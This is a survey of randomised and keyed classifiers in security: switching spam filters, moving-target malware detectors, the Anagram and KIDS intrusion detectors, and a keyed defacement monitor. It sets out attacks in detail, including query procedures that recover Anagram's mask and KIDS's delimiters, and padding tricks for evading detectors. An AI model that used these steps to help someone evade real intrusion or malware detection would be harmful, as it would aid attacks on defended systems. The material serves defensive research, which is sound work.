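Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, looked at filters of any accuracy and reached a less encouraging result. They first considered a single fixed filter, and proved that if a learner can efficiently find a good filter in some family of models, an attacker can efficiently copy that filter from its outputs. The attacker can use the outputs as labelled examples, and has an easier task than the defender in one respect, because some model in the family is guaranteed to fit them perfectly.

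Even a passive observer who sees the filter's outputs on ordinary mail can build a copy of the filter, though the copy may still be wrong about altered messages.

Now suppose the defender has two filters and uses the less accurate one with probability *p*, which is at most one half. The two filters give different outputs on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best single copy is the filter that the defender uses more often. It is wrong only when the defender uses the other filter and the two filters also differ, so its error rate is

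$$\Delta \cdot p$$

Switching at random between two good filters causes few errors in an attacker's copy, because the filters can differ only on inputs where at least one of them is wrong. If their error rates are 4 and 6 per cent, they differ on at most 10 per cent of inputs. Even if a fair coin chooses the filter each time, an attacker's copy of either one will match the output at least 95 per cent of the time.

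Vorobeychik and Li saw this in an experiment with emails from the energy company Enron. They split the features into two groups, trained a filter on each and switched between the filters at random. This made copying noticeably less accurate when the filters had few training examples. With more examples, the two filters became more alike and the advantage faded.

A defender also has to consider ordinary mistakes, because switching means sometimes using the worse filter. Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the error rate of the worse filter and ε<sub>2</sub> that of the better one, and let β be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the defender puts on confusing the attacker. The defender then chooses *p* to maximise

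$$\beta\,\Delta\,p - (1-\beta)\,\bigl(\varepsilon_2 + p\,(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)\bigr)$$

This is linear in *p*, so the best value of *p* is at one end of its range. The defender should flip a fair coin if βΔ is greater than (1 − β)(ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>), and always use the better filter if βΔ is smaller. With error rates of 4 and 6 per cent and Δ at 10 per cent, the coin is better whenever β is above one sixth. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because one might expect the best mix to shift gradually towards the better filter.

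They then modelled the attack itself. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input that is certain to get past a particular filter. If the defender happens to use the other filter, the input still passes with probability 1 − Δ. The defender's best reply is again a fair coin, whatever the filters' error rates, and the attack then succeeds with probability

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

With Δ at 10 per cent, switching reduces the attacker's success from 100 to 95 per cent. In the guessing game, the rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" differ in every round, so Δ is 1 and the same formula puts the attacker's success at one half, which is why a coin flip helped so much there. More accurate filters are more alike, so switching between them gives less protection against a targeted attack. Vorobeychik and Li thought this result showed the limits of considering only targeted attacks, and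 did not take it as a reason to recommend bad filters.

The 95 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the two filters disagree about a crafted input as often as about an ordinary one. A spam message that barely gets past one filter may score as much more suspicious on another, in which case switching would help more. But an attacker who knows the correct classification and both families of models may be able to find an input that gets past both filters, and then switching does not help.

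In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs instead of crafting one. The defender should usually use the more accurate filter against such an attack. Switching between filters can still help, for example if it leads the attacker to target a filter that is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li thought that most spam was closer to this kind of attack, while phishing emails written for one victim were closer to the targeted kind.

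Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic about switching. They computed the best mix of algorithms for a defender who must commit to it before the attacker responds, and reported reasonable accuracy even against attacks that carried no penalty for the attacker and could reduce an algorithm's accuracy to zero. No mix could achieve this if a single attack defeated every algorithm in it, so the result again depends on how different the models are.

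### Repeating every probe

Lowd and Meek had objected that an attacker can overcome randomness by repeating queries. Sethi and colleagues tested this objection with a detector made of 50 linear models, each trained on a random half of the features. If 80 per cent of the models classified an input as legitimate, the detector accepted it with a probability of 80 per cent.

The attacker, who did not know how the detector worked, sent probes and generated new attacks from those the detector accepted. Sethi and colleagues tested this attack on five datasets, including features of phishing web pages and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Randomness lowered the attacker's success rate by an average of 23 per cent compared with a detector that always followed the majority of its models.

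A second attacker sent every probe five times and kept only those that the detector accepted every time. An input with an even chance of acceptance passes this test only once in 32 attempts, while one with a 98 per cent chance passes it nine times in ten. The attacker was therefore left mostly with inputs that nearly all the models accept. This raised the success rate by 17 per cent, to within about 5 per cent of the rate against the detector without randomness. The price was at most five times as many probes. (Repetition also works against image classifiers that randomise, as a later section describes.)

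This attacker could use any input that got through. A spammer who must keep a particular sales pitch has fewer inputs to choose from and may not find one that all the models accept.

Sethi and colleagues proposed instead that defenders withhold information from the deployed model. They removed a random half of the features before training, so that no number of queries could reveal how important those features were. About 99 per cent of attacks still succeeded, but they were easier to notice because the attacker no longer knew how to imitate legitimate inputs in every respect. On the phishing data, models trained on all the features clearly disagreed on 56 per cent of the successful attacks, compared with 19 per cent when the deployed detector used every feature. The detector's accuracy fell from 93 to 89 per cent.

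### Moving targets in malware detection

The most thorough test of switching detectors is *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023). It covers four published defences that each change their models in a different way.

| Defence | How it classifies a program | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Asks several variants of one neural network, and treats the program as an attack if too few of them agree | Builds new variants while the system is idle |
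| Morphence | Uses the most confident of several variants of one model | Replaces the variants after a fixed number of queries |
| MTDeep | Uses one of several models, according to the solution of a game between attacker and defender | Can pick a different model for each program |
| StratDef | Uses one of several models of different types, chosen so that few attacks work on all of them | Can pick a different model for each program |

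Rashid and Such trained these defences on two collections of Android programs, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The input to each detector is a long list of a program's yes/no features, such as whether it uses a certain permission or contacts a certain network address. For comparison, they also tested fixed detectors, such as a single neural network trained on examples of attacks.

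In the transfer attack, the attacker submits up to about 1,500 programs to the detector and records the outputs. The attacker uses this data to train four substitute models of different types, then alters a piece of malware until it gets past at least three of them before sending it to the detector. Using different types helps because the attacker does not know which model the detector will use. On the two Android collections, this attack did considerably better than older methods that used only neural networks as substitutes.

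The query attack needs no substitutes. The attacker copies features from harmless programs into the malware, one at a time, and queries the detector after each change. An attacker without the training data picks the features at random, while one with the data starts with those most common in harmless programs.

The table gives the average percentage of attempts that got past the detectors, with the highest result for any detector in brackets. The transfer attack's averages include the older methods, and its percentages count only malware that had already got past the substitutes.

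| Attack | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, without the training data | 56 (96) | 50 (96) | 13 (42) |
| Query, without the training data | 72 (99) | 90 (100) | 69 (91) |
| Query, with the training data | 85 (99) | 80 (100) | 91 (94) |

Even without the training data, the query attack evaded most of the detectors with fewer than 100 queries on the Android datasets and fewer than 150 on the Windows dataset. The transfer attack did worse on Windows programs partly because the attacker could only add features to them, but could also remove some features from Android malware.

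Having the training data helped the query attack more than it helped in building substitutes. Against the defences that changed most, substitutes trained on the detector's outputs could work better than those trained on its original data. Rashid and Such suggest that the outputs capture the detector's behaviour more closely, even though the attacker has far fewer of them.

Several of the moving defences changed very little. Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful piece of malware 100 times, and it got past DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep every time. MTDeep's calculations led it to use the same model every time, and DeepMTD changes only when it is idle. These two did no better than detectors designed to stay fixed.

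Morphence does change its models, but an attacker can find out when. Rashid and Such submitted one program 10,000 times and inferred from changes in the output that Morphence replaced its models after at most 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish the attack before the models change. On AndroZoo, about 100 labelled programs were enough for the transfer attack to get past nearly all the moving defences more than 80 per cent of the time.

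StratDef held up best overall. The transfer attack got past it less than 1 per cent of the time on AndroZoo, and the query attack without training data about 20 per cent of the time on DREBIN. The query attack with training data often got past it. Malware that had got past StratDef once through the transfer attack did so again in 53 per cent of attempts on Windows and 95 per cent on DREBIN. On Windows, StratDef thus behaved much like a random choice between models that really differ, while on DREBIN the attacker could mostly reuse malware that had already worked.

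These attacks changed lists of features. Rashid and Such allowed only changes that should leave the malware functional, and described ways to make them in real code, such as adding instructions that never run. They did not build the altered programs, so the rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice.

For future defences, they recommend combining different types of model and switching between them based on time or at random, rather than after a number of queries, because the attacker controls how many queries are sent. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they also advise designers to assume that settings such as the query limit will leak. They suggest that detectors also look for suspicious sequences of queries, since a detector that only switches models cannot detect repeated submissions of the same malware with one feature changed.

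## Intrusion detectors with a secret key, and how the keys were recovered

The last section covered malware detectors that change their models to make their behaviour harder to predict. Some designers of network intrusion detectors instead kept a single procedure and made its decisions depend on a secret key. They were most worried about mimicry attacks.

A network packet's payload is the content it carries, such as a request for a web page. A payload anomaly detector learns a model of the payloads a site normally receives and raises an alarm when one looks too unusual, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

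In a mimicry attack, the attacker disguises an exploit as normal traffic. An early target was PAYL, a 2004 detector that modelled how often each byte value occurs in a site's packets. *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (Pastrana Portillo, 2014) describes how Kolesnikov and colleagues evaded it. The attacker records traffic on its way to the site to learn which bytes are normal there, then encrypts the exploit by swapping unusual bytes for normal ones, attaches a short program that reverses the swap on arrival, and pads the packet with more normal bytes. The attacker can learn enough about PAYL's model by passively observing its training inputs, without sending any queries.

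### Anagram

Padding fools PAYL because PAYL counts single bytes and ignores their order. *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) replaced PAYL with a detector that looks at longer sequences. If the sequences are five bytes long, "GET /index" contains six of them, from "GET /" to "index".

There are about a trillion possible five-byte sequences, far too many for training to show how common each one is. Anagram therefore records only which sequences have occurred. If a packet contains *T* sequences, and *N*<sub>new</sub> of them never occurred in training, its score is

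$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T}$$

A packet with 1,000 sequences, 150 of them new, scores 0.15. Anagram raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

To save memory, Anagram stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions (fixed calculations that turn any input into a number) convert each sequence into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks whether the bits at that sequence's positions are all 1. A stored sequence always passes this check, but a new one occasionally passes too, because other sequences have set the same bits. Two megabytes are enough for about 5.6 million sequences.

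A second Bloom filter holds sequences from known attacks and viruses. If a new sequence also appears there, it counts five times, so a score can exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a web server at Columbia University and tested it on the next 72 hours, together with several real worms and other attacks. At thresholds that caught every attack in the test, Anagram with five-byte sequences raised false alarms on 0.006 per cent of normal packets, compared with 0.089 per cent for a version that used frequencies. These rates therefore describe a well-tuned detector. On this server, a rate of 0.01 per cent meant about one false alarm an hour.

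They also adapted the attack on PAYL, padding the packets with long web addresses from the target site. In the most heavily padded version, 1,191 of each packet's 1,460 bytes were padding. Anagram still detected every attack, because at least 15 to 20 per cent of the sequences had to carry code. But catching the longest packets required a lower threshold, which raised the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent.

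A more patient attacker could put a single instruction in each packet and fill the rest with padding. Wang and colleagues estimated that a detector would have to flag 10 to 25 per cent of all packets to catch this. They thought even that rate could be useful if the site sent flagged packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them.

### A secret mask

Wang and colleagues also wanted to stop attackers from knowing where to put the padding. Anagram therefore splits each packet in two with a secret mask, a random string of 0s and 1s that might be 100 digits long, repeated along the length of the packet. The bytes that line up with 0s form one part and those that line up with 1s form the other. Anagram scores each part separately against the same model and uses the higher score.

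For example, a 100-byte packet might contain 20 consecutive bytes of exploit code. If we count unusual bytes instead of sequences for simplicity, 20 per cent of the packet is unusual without a mask. If the mask puts all 20 bytes into a 40-byte part, half of that part is unusual. The attacker could lower that share with more padding, but does not know which positions belong to the part.

A completely random mask would break up nearly every sequence and ruin the detection. Wang and colleagues therefore required every run of 0s or 1s in the mask to be at least ten digits long, and neither part of the divided packet to be more than twice the size of the other. Under these rules, a mask of length 100 can divide a packet in at most about 4.5 million ways. On average, the false-alarm rate was about the same as without a mask, though it varied more.

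They assumed that attackers could not learn the mask before breaking into the machine that ran the detector.

### Recovering the mask

*Randomized Anagram revisited* (2014), by Pastrana and colleagues, showed that an attacker can learn the mask by querying the detector. Pastrana Portillo's thesis gives the full procedure. The attacker submits packets and sees whether each one raises an alarm. The attack requires a byte that hardly ever occurs in normal traffic, such as a control character.

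In the following example, a mask assigns positions 1–12 and 26–40 of a packet to part A and positions 13–25 to part B. The detector raises an alarm when either part contains at least four rare bytes, a rule chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. Start with a normal packet and put the rare byte in positions 1 to 10. All ten fall in part A, so the alarm goes off.
2. Restore the original bytes one at a time, starting from position 10, until the alarm stops. This happens when three rare bytes are left. One more rare byte in part A would now set off the alarm again.
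3. Put a single extra rare byte in position 11, then move it to position 12, and so on to the end. The alarm goes off at 11 and 12, stays silent from 13 to 25 and goes off again from 26 to 40.

The attacker now knows the whole mask, after about 40 queries. The first step works because every run must be at least ten positions long, so the first ten positions belong to the same part. Wang and colleagues had introduced this minimum length to keep the detector accurate.

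Pastrana Portillo also attacked masks that divide a packet into more than two parts. For these, the attacker repeats the steps from the first position not yet assigned to a part. The first step may take several attempts, because ten rare bytes do not always set off the alarm. If they do not, the attacker has to try another normal packet.

With real packets, the attacker sometimes misses a border between two parts, because the score hardly changes if the extra byte lands among sequences that are already new. The attacker therefore repeats the procedure with many starting packets and accepts a border if it is found with at least half of them. The table gives the average share of the mask that the attack got wrong, over masks of 128 to 256 bytes.

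| Parts in the mask | With 10 starting packets | With 40 starting packets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 4% |
| 6 | 64% | 8% |
| 7 | 68% | 7% |

With 40 starting packets, the attack took between 40 seconds and two minutes of computing time. Pastrana Portillo reports an average of between 100 and 6,000 queries. The lower end looks too small for 40 packets, since moving one byte across a 128-byte mask in each packet takes roughly 5,000 queries. The thesis plots the number of queries on an axis that extends to 400,000, so some runs may have needed many more than the average.

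Getting the answers may be harder for the attacker than sending the queries. Anyone can send packets to a public web server, but its detector does not normally report alarms to the sender. Pastrana Portillo suggests that an attacker might have an accomplice inside the organisation, or notice that suspicious packets take longer to process. A consultant hired to test the detector could query it freely. Pastrana Portillo does not claim that the attack is feasible in practice, but argues that designers should not assume it is impossible.

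### When the mask helps the attacker

An attacker who knows the mask can do better against Anagram than if Anagram had no mask. The mask cuts up each packet and joins pieces that were not next to each other, which creates new sequences even in normal packets. The defender has to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The detector then allows more unusual content, which an attacker who knows where the cuts are can exploit.

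Pastrana Portillo demonstrated this with a short script that opens a pop-up window in a visitor's browser. He assumed that Anagram's list of known bad sequences contains the tag `<script>`, because the tag is common in such attacks. The attacker places the tag across a border in the mask, so that `<scr` goes into one part and `ipt>` into the other, and neither matches the list. Comments containing normal text fill the rest of the packet.

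| Version of the attack | Score without a mask | Score with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| With ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| With padding fitted to the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The masked detector's threshold was 0.55, so the fitted version passed easily. The unmasked detector had a lower threshold and caught the version with ordinary padding at 0.45. By these figures, ordinary padding would also have passed the masked detector, at 0.53, without any knowledge of the mask. In this single example, the mask weakened the detector even before the attacker recovered the key.

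The proposed countermeasure is to draw a new mask for every packet. The attacker then cannot combine the answers to different queries, because each answer depends on a different mask. Pastrana Portillo did not test how this would affect detection. The detector would still need a higher threshold, because every mask splits normal text.

### KIDS and its secret delimiters

Anagram's mask affects only how the detector scores a packet, but the key in KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System) also affects training. Mrdovic and Drazenovic introduced KIDS in 2010, building on an earlier version that Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) described in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*. They wanted a detector that, like a modern cipher, stays secure when attackers know everything about it except the key.

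The detector cuts each payload into words at certain characters, called delimiters. If these include the space, the slash, the question mark and the equals sign, it cuts "GET /news?id=7" into "GET", "news", "id" and "7". If the delimiters are the letter "e" and the equals sign instead, the words are "GET /n", "ws?id" and "7". During training, the detector stores every word that occurs in normal traffic. In the 2008 version, a packet's score is the percentage of its words that are new:

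$$100 \times \frac{\text{new words}}{\text{all words}}$$

Mrdovic and Perunicic were looking for the best set of delimiters when they realised that many different sets would work. Each set produces its own list of normal words, so a site can pick a set at random and use it as its secret key.

They tested this on web traffic to their department at the University of Sarajevo and on 15 attacks they generated with Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. They first used 20 delimiters that suit web traffic, then tried several random keys and reported two in detail. One normal packet stood out from the rest in a week of traffic, and the table shows its score under each key.

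| Delimiters | Words learned | Score of the odd normal packet | Lowest score of any attack packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen for web traffic | 33,000 | 64 | 55 |
| 20 random | 42,000 | 47 | 55 |
| 15 random | 50,000 | 51 | 56 |

Most normal packets scored below 10 under every key. With a threshold of 20 and the standard delimiters, the detector caught all the attacks and raised between one and ten false alarms a day. The random keys therefore did little harm to accuracy, at least on this traffic.

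Mrdovic and Perunicic then tried a mimicry attack. Four of their 15 attacks exploited a flaw in the Apache web server and left room for arbitrary characters. Mrdovic and Perunicic filled it with normal words separated by a standard delimiter, as in "GET.GET.GET". Against the detector with standard delimiters, the four attacks' scores fell from 76–79 to 45–59. The scores were still well above 20, but the drop showed how padding could help an attacker.

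Under the random keys, the same padding raised the scores. With the 20 random delimiters, for example, the scores rose from 55–67 to 62–68. That key includes the capital letter E but not the full stop, so the detector cuts "GET.GET.GET" into "G", "T.G", "T.G" and "T". "T.G" is unlikely to occur in normal traffic.

Mrdovic and Perunicic concluded that evasion without the key would be extremely difficult. But their simulated attacker prepared the packets for the wrong delimiters and did not try to find the right ones.

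### Testing one delimiter at a time

Tapiador and colleagues tried to recover the key in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015). They considered two kinds of querying attacker. One sees each packet's score, while the other sees only whether the packet raises an alarm. They found that both can recover the key with few queries, and called the task "extremely simple" for anyone who gets such feedback.

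A toy version of the detector shows why. The key can be any subset of the six characters `/`, `.`, `?`, `=`, `&` and `;`, so there are 64 possible keys. The detector raises an alarm if more than 20 per cent of a packet's words are new. The attacker has a normal ten-word request that ends in "home", and the detector has learned all ten words.

If the attacker can see scores, one packet is enough to test whether the question mark is a delimiter. The attacker replaces the final "home" with "home?home". If the question mark is a delimiter, the detector finds two known words and the score stays at 0. Otherwise "home?home" is one new word out of ten, and the score rises to 10. The attacker can test the other five characters with five more packets.

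If the attacker sees only alarms, this packet reveals nothing, because both scores are below 20. The attacker first has to bring the packet close to the threshold, as in the attack on Anagram:

1. Turn other words in the request into nonsense, one at a time. The third one brings the score to 30 and sets off the alarm.
2. Restore the third word. The packet now has two new words out of ten, scores exactly 20 and passes.
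3. Replace "home" with "home?home". If the question mark is a delimiter, two of 11 words are new, the score is 18 and the packet passes. Otherwise three of ten are new, the score is 30 and the alarm goes off.
4. Repeat step 3 with each of the other characters.

The attacker needs three queries to prepare the packet and six to test the characters. These nine queries identify any of the 64 keys.

The number of keys grows much faster than the number of queries. Mrdovic and Perunicic chose their 20 random delimiters from 119 possible byte values, which allows more than 10<sup>22</sup> keys. An attacker who tested each value separately would need only 119 tests. The real attack is somewhat harder than the simplified version, because letters can be delimiters too. If "m" is one of them, the detector cuts "home" in two, and the attacker has to find another test word.

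### Why a large number of keys did not help

An attacker can recover the keys of Anagram and KIDS one piece at a time. Similarly, a bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief would need at most 40 tries if each dial clicked at the right digit. Anagram's key is a mask that assigns each position in the packet to a part, and the attacker can build a packet in which only one of these assignments affects whether the detector raises an alarm. KIDS's key is a set of delimiters that includes or excludes each byte value, and the attacker can test one value while keeping everything else the same.

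Making the key longer hardly helps in such a design. If KIDS allowed ten more characters as possible delimiters, and any subset could be the key, there would be 1,024 times as many keys, but the attacker would need only about ten more tests. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces the same kind of gibberish as a key with every digit wrong, so the attacker cannot improve a guess step by step.

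Giving a detector this property is hard because every key has to leave enough of the traffic's structure intact to tell normal packets from attacks. Anagram's masks keep runs of at least ten bytes together for this reason, and the attack on the mask begins with one of those runs. Pastrana Portillo considers this the main problem with randomised detectors and calls secrecy and accurate detection "somehow contradictory goals".

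### Whether such detectors can be repaired

A defender could change the key before an attacker recovers it. Anagram's mask plays no part in training, so Anagram can change it freely, even for every packet. KIDS needs a new list of normal words for every new key. Mrdovic and Perunicic wrote that this retraining takes only minutes and can run automatically, but the site has to keep records of its normal traffic. Daily retraining would do little against an attacker who needs only a few hundred queries. Mrdovic and Perunicic also warned that some keys might be weaker than others, and left how to choose and replace keys to later research.

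Pastrana Portillo also argues that the features a detector computes from each packet should ideally come from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an attacker who knew which feature values the detector accepts would then struggle to construct a packet that has them. The thesis recommends longer byte sequences as a step in this direction, but does not propose a one-way function that would preserve enough information for detection.

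Wang and colleagues also planned to vary the length of the sequences at random. An attacker would then have to find the length too, but a fixed secret length would be a very short key. Anagram worked best with sequences of about five or six bytes, so an attacker could try each plausible length.

Even an unrecoverable key might not prevent evasion, because an attacker can keep changing an exploit until it passes, as the attackers of spam and malware filters did in the last section. A defender therefore needs to show both that queries do not reveal the key and that they do not help an attacker find a successful exploit without it. Mrdovic and Perunicic tested neither, and Tapiador and colleagues concluded that KIDS is less secure than its designers claimed.

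Later work on keyed learning, covered in the next section, lets a key determine many more of the learner's choices. Because single detectors are hard to protect, Pastrana Portillo instead assumes in the rest of the thesis that attackers will get past some of them, and looks for the way to protect a network of information-sharing detectors with the fewest resources.

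## A web site monitor trained with a secret key

The key in KIDS determined only which characters the detector uses to split a packet into words, and an attacker could test those characters one by one. In *Defacement Detection with Passive Adversaries*, Bergadano, Carretto and colleagues (2019) used a secret key to determine nearly every choice that a learner makes. They applied this in a program that monitors web sites for defacement, and a large manufacturing company used the program.

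Defacement is the unauthorised alteration of a web site. Attackers replace pages or insert text and pictures, usually to spread a message, to intimidate or to mislead. According to MITRE's *External Defacement*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, attackers can also use a defaced site to prepare later attacks. Zone-H, a site that collects reports of defacements, recorded about a million a year in the eight years to 2016.

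Comparing each live page with a stored, approved copy would cause many false alarms on a large site, because staff, suppliers and advertisers change pages all the time. An attacker who controls the publishing system may also be able to change the stored copy. Borgolte, Kruegel and Vigna (2015) point out in *Meerkat* that most methods that watch the server's files miss the most common attack techniques, which are injecting code or data and hijacking the domain name system. A hijacker sends visitors to a different server and leaves the original files untouched.

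A learned detector instead judges whether a page looks more like the site's normal pages or like a defacement. Some defacements are still hard to catch, such as one in which attackers replaced the departures on an international airport's site with unlikely tropical destinations.

### Why a defacer can copy the detector

The learner needs examples of normal pages, which anyone can get from the site itself, and of defaced pages, which Zone-H publishes. A defacer can therefore download everything the detector learned from, with the right labels, whereas a spammer usually cannot read the legitimate mail in a victim's inbox. If the method is also public, the defacer can train their own copy of the detector and test defacements on it until one passes.

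Defacers also have a strong reason to work this way, because they can hardly probe the real detector. Every probe is an actual defacement, and an owner who notices one will close the hole that let the attacker in. Bergadano and colleagues therefore focused on passive observers.

### What the key fixes

An ordinary learner has a family of possible models *H*, a training set *S* and a penalty *J*, which is larger for models that the learner's designer considers implausible, such as very complicated ones. It looks for the model with the lowest sum of training errors and penalty. In keyed learning, a secret key *k* modifies all three ingredients, and the learner finds

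$$f_k = \arg\min_{f \in H_k} \left( \sum_{(x,y) \in S_k} g(f(x), y) + J_k(f) \right)$$

Here *y* is the correct label of the example *x*, and *g* is 0 if the model labels *x* correctly and 1 if it does not. *H*<sub>k</sub> might contain only models that use certain features, *S*<sub>k</sub> is the part of the training set that the key selects, and *J*<sub>k</sub> is the penalty that the key sets. The attacker knows *H*, *S*, *J* and how a key modifies them, but not the key.

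Bergadano and colleagues used a 128-bit key. It has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many to try, but 128 bits are too few to spell out a separate choice for each of several hundred features and examples. They therefore stretch the key with HMAC, a standard calculation that combines a key with a message and returns a fixed number of bits, which nobody can predict without the key. Starting from a value *s* that may be public, the program computes

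$$A_0 = s, \qquad A_i = \text{HMAC}(k, A_{i-1})$$

and then joins the following outputs end to end, where ‖ means "followed by":

$$\text{HMAC}(k, A_1 \,\|\, s) \;\|\; \text{HMAC}(k, A_2 \,\|\, s) \;\|\; \dots$$

If HMAC returns 256 bits, four rounds give 1,024 bits, and the program can run more rounds if it needs more bits. This is a simplified version of a method from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Stretching does not increase the number of possible keys.

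The program reads its choices from this stream in a fixed order.

1. One bit for each feature decides whether the learner may use it. Some features need a number as well, such as "how many lines are longer than *n* characters", and the next few bits supply it. Suppose the stream begins 1, 0, 1, 1010000. The learner uses the first feature, skips the second and uses the third with *n* = 80, which is 1010000 in binary.
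2. Further bits select the training examples. The owner can give important examples, such as earlier versions of the page, a better chance of selection.
3. The remaining bits determine the timing and other settings.

The key can also determine the learning algorithm and its parameters, such as the minimum number of examples a branch of a decision tree must cover. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of questions about its features. Bergadano and colleagues recommend keeping a master key and deriving a new key from it for each period, so that an attacker who watches the alarms for a long time cannot combine what they reveal.

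### How the monitor works

One scheduler starts page checks, and another starts new rounds of training. Both use a list of pages with weights. If the home page has weight 5, the news page 3 and the contact page 2, the scheduler makes a table with ten entries, five of them for the home page. It then divides an HMAC output by ten and uses the remainder to pick an entry. In the long run, half the checks go to the home page, but an outsider cannot tell which page is next. The scheduler also uses HMAC to choose a delay in milliseconds, up to a set maximum.

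If the check times were not secret, a defacer could alter a page just after one check and restore it before the next. Keeping them secret helps mainly against such short defacements, since a page that stays defaced will eventually be checked. The training times are also secret, which makes it harder to guess when the model changes.

The monitor checks the site from several undisclosed internet addresses, because an attacker who recognised the monitor could show it the original page and show everyone else the defaced one.

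Each check has up to five steps:

1. Download the page with its images and scripts, and log a failure if it is unavailable.
2. Compare it with the last saved version. If the page is the same, or at least its text is, the check ends. Most checks end here.
3. Run a set of fixed tests. These look, for example, for the company logo in its usual place, an unexpected language, scripts from unknown sources, a change of more than 10 per cent in the number of images, and suspicious words, including words inside pictures.
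4. Run the learned test, in which the model labels the page as normal or defaced. Its features include the main colours, the number of links, the structure of the page and the download time.
5. Combine the results into one of four levels: no alarm, information, warning or critical. A critical result can send a message to a human operator, whose verdict then becomes a new training example.

Bergadano and colleagues found that simple fixed tests work very well, and that checking for the right logo in the right place catches many real defacements. But these tests do not depend on the key. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the owner has to assume that a defacer can run them too, so only the learned test, the timing and some alarm thresholds are unpredictable.

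### Three days on a newspaper's site

Bergadano and colleagues did not expect real defacements during the trials, so they created their own. They monitored ten pages of a major news site every ten minutes for three days, about 4,300 checks in total. At random times, a program redirected the monitor to a local server with a substitute page, which was either a known defacement from Zone-H, a page from another newspaper, or an altered version of the original. None of the defacements had been in the training data.

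The monitor missed one of 150 defacements. Ten of its 174 critical alarms, about 6 per cent, were false, and it also raised 266 unnecessary warnings. Many of the warnings followed large but ordinary changes, and an article about a hacking incident caused one group of them. Bergadano and colleagues conclude that the monitor recognised every injected defacement, although their results list the one it missed.

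The learned test on its own raised no false alarms but missed 18 per cent of the defacements. When the monitor caught these, it therefore did so mostly through its fixed tests, which a defacer can imitate without the key.

### An attacker with the key and one without

A second experiment tested the key. It used one page of the newspaper and only the learned test, a random forest. A random forest is a large group of decision trees that vote. The key determined only which features the forest used. The simulated attacker had the whole training set and a separate collection of defacements to choose from.

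An attacker who knew the key trained a random forest with the same features as the monitor and picked a defacement that this forest labelled as normal, while an attacker without the key picked a defacement at random.

| Attacker | Defacements that got past the detector | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the key | 88% | 11.11% |
| Does not know the key | 25% | 10.81% |

The attacker with the key did not always succeed, because training a random forest also involves randomness, so two forests trained on the same features and data can differ.

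Bergadano and colleagues take the gap between 88 and 25 per cent as evidence that keyed learning is effective. The gap does show that an attacker who knows the exact recipe is dangerous, but the attacker without the key never trained a model, despite having all the data. The 25 per cent is how often the detector misses a randomly chosen defacement, and a detector without a key would also have such a rate. A realistic attacker would at least train a forest on all the features, or guess a key and train with that. Either approach might do nearly as well as having the key, or no better than chance, and the experiment does not show which.

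The referee reports published with *Defacement Detection with Passive Adversaries* show that the authors added this experiment only after one referee had asked for a test against an attacker in two successive rounds of review. Another referee wanted a comparison between two detectors that used the same features, one with a key and one without. The new experiment varied what the attacker knew, so it did not provide that comparison.

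### A year on a manufacturer's site

The manufacturing company's site had about 260 active pages. The monitor checked the 15 most important pages every five minutes and the whole site once an hour, or roughly 10,000 checks a day. The company was replacing its entire site, so the monitor started on an unfinished version.

| Period | Critical | Warnings | Notifications sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, months 1–2 | 393 | 324 | 66 |
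| Set-up, months 3–4 | 258 | 0 | 6 |
| Maintenance, eight months | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the first four months, only 72 of 975 critical results and warnings led to a notification. Most alerts had an obvious cause. At first, many pages were empty or contained mock text. Around the launch of the new site, the publishing system had an error, then staff began to insert the content, and later the system shut down for a while. The fourth month had only three critical results, all from a known bug that sometimes made the monitor's browser load an empty page. When staff made a change that affected every page that month, the monitor's scores rose but stayed below the alert threshold.

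Two notifications in eight months is a light burden for the people who answer them. The trial did not measure how many defacements the monitor would miss, because no real defacement occurred and Bergadano and colleagues did not simulate any on this site. They explain that a detected defacer gets no second attempt, and that known defacements elsewhere are a poor guide to what an attacker would do to this company, so a simulation would have required too many assumptions about the attacker.

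They also state that changing the key changes the classifier unpredictably. The scheme's value depends on how often models with different keys disagree, but they give no figures for this.

### Two features and a two-bit key

A toy detector shows what such a comparison could look like. Its two features measure how closely a page resembles the site's earlier pages and how closely it resembles known defacements. Both run from 0 to 100, and all combinations are equally common. A page counts as defaced if it resembles known defacements more closely than it resembles the site's earlier pages.

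The key has two bits, one for each feature. The site's secret key is 10, so its model uses only one feature, the page's resemblance to the site. The best rule the model can learn is to call a page defaced if that resemblance is below 50. An attacker who knows everything but the key guesses one of its four possible values and trains a model with it.

| Attacker's guess | Rule learned: "defaced" if | Disagreement with the site's model |
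|---|---|---|
| 00 | A coin lands heads (no features to use) | 50% |
| 01 | Resemblance to defacements is above 50 | 50% |
| 10 | Resemblance to the site is below 50 | 0% |
| 11 | Resemblance to defacements is the larger of the two | 25% |

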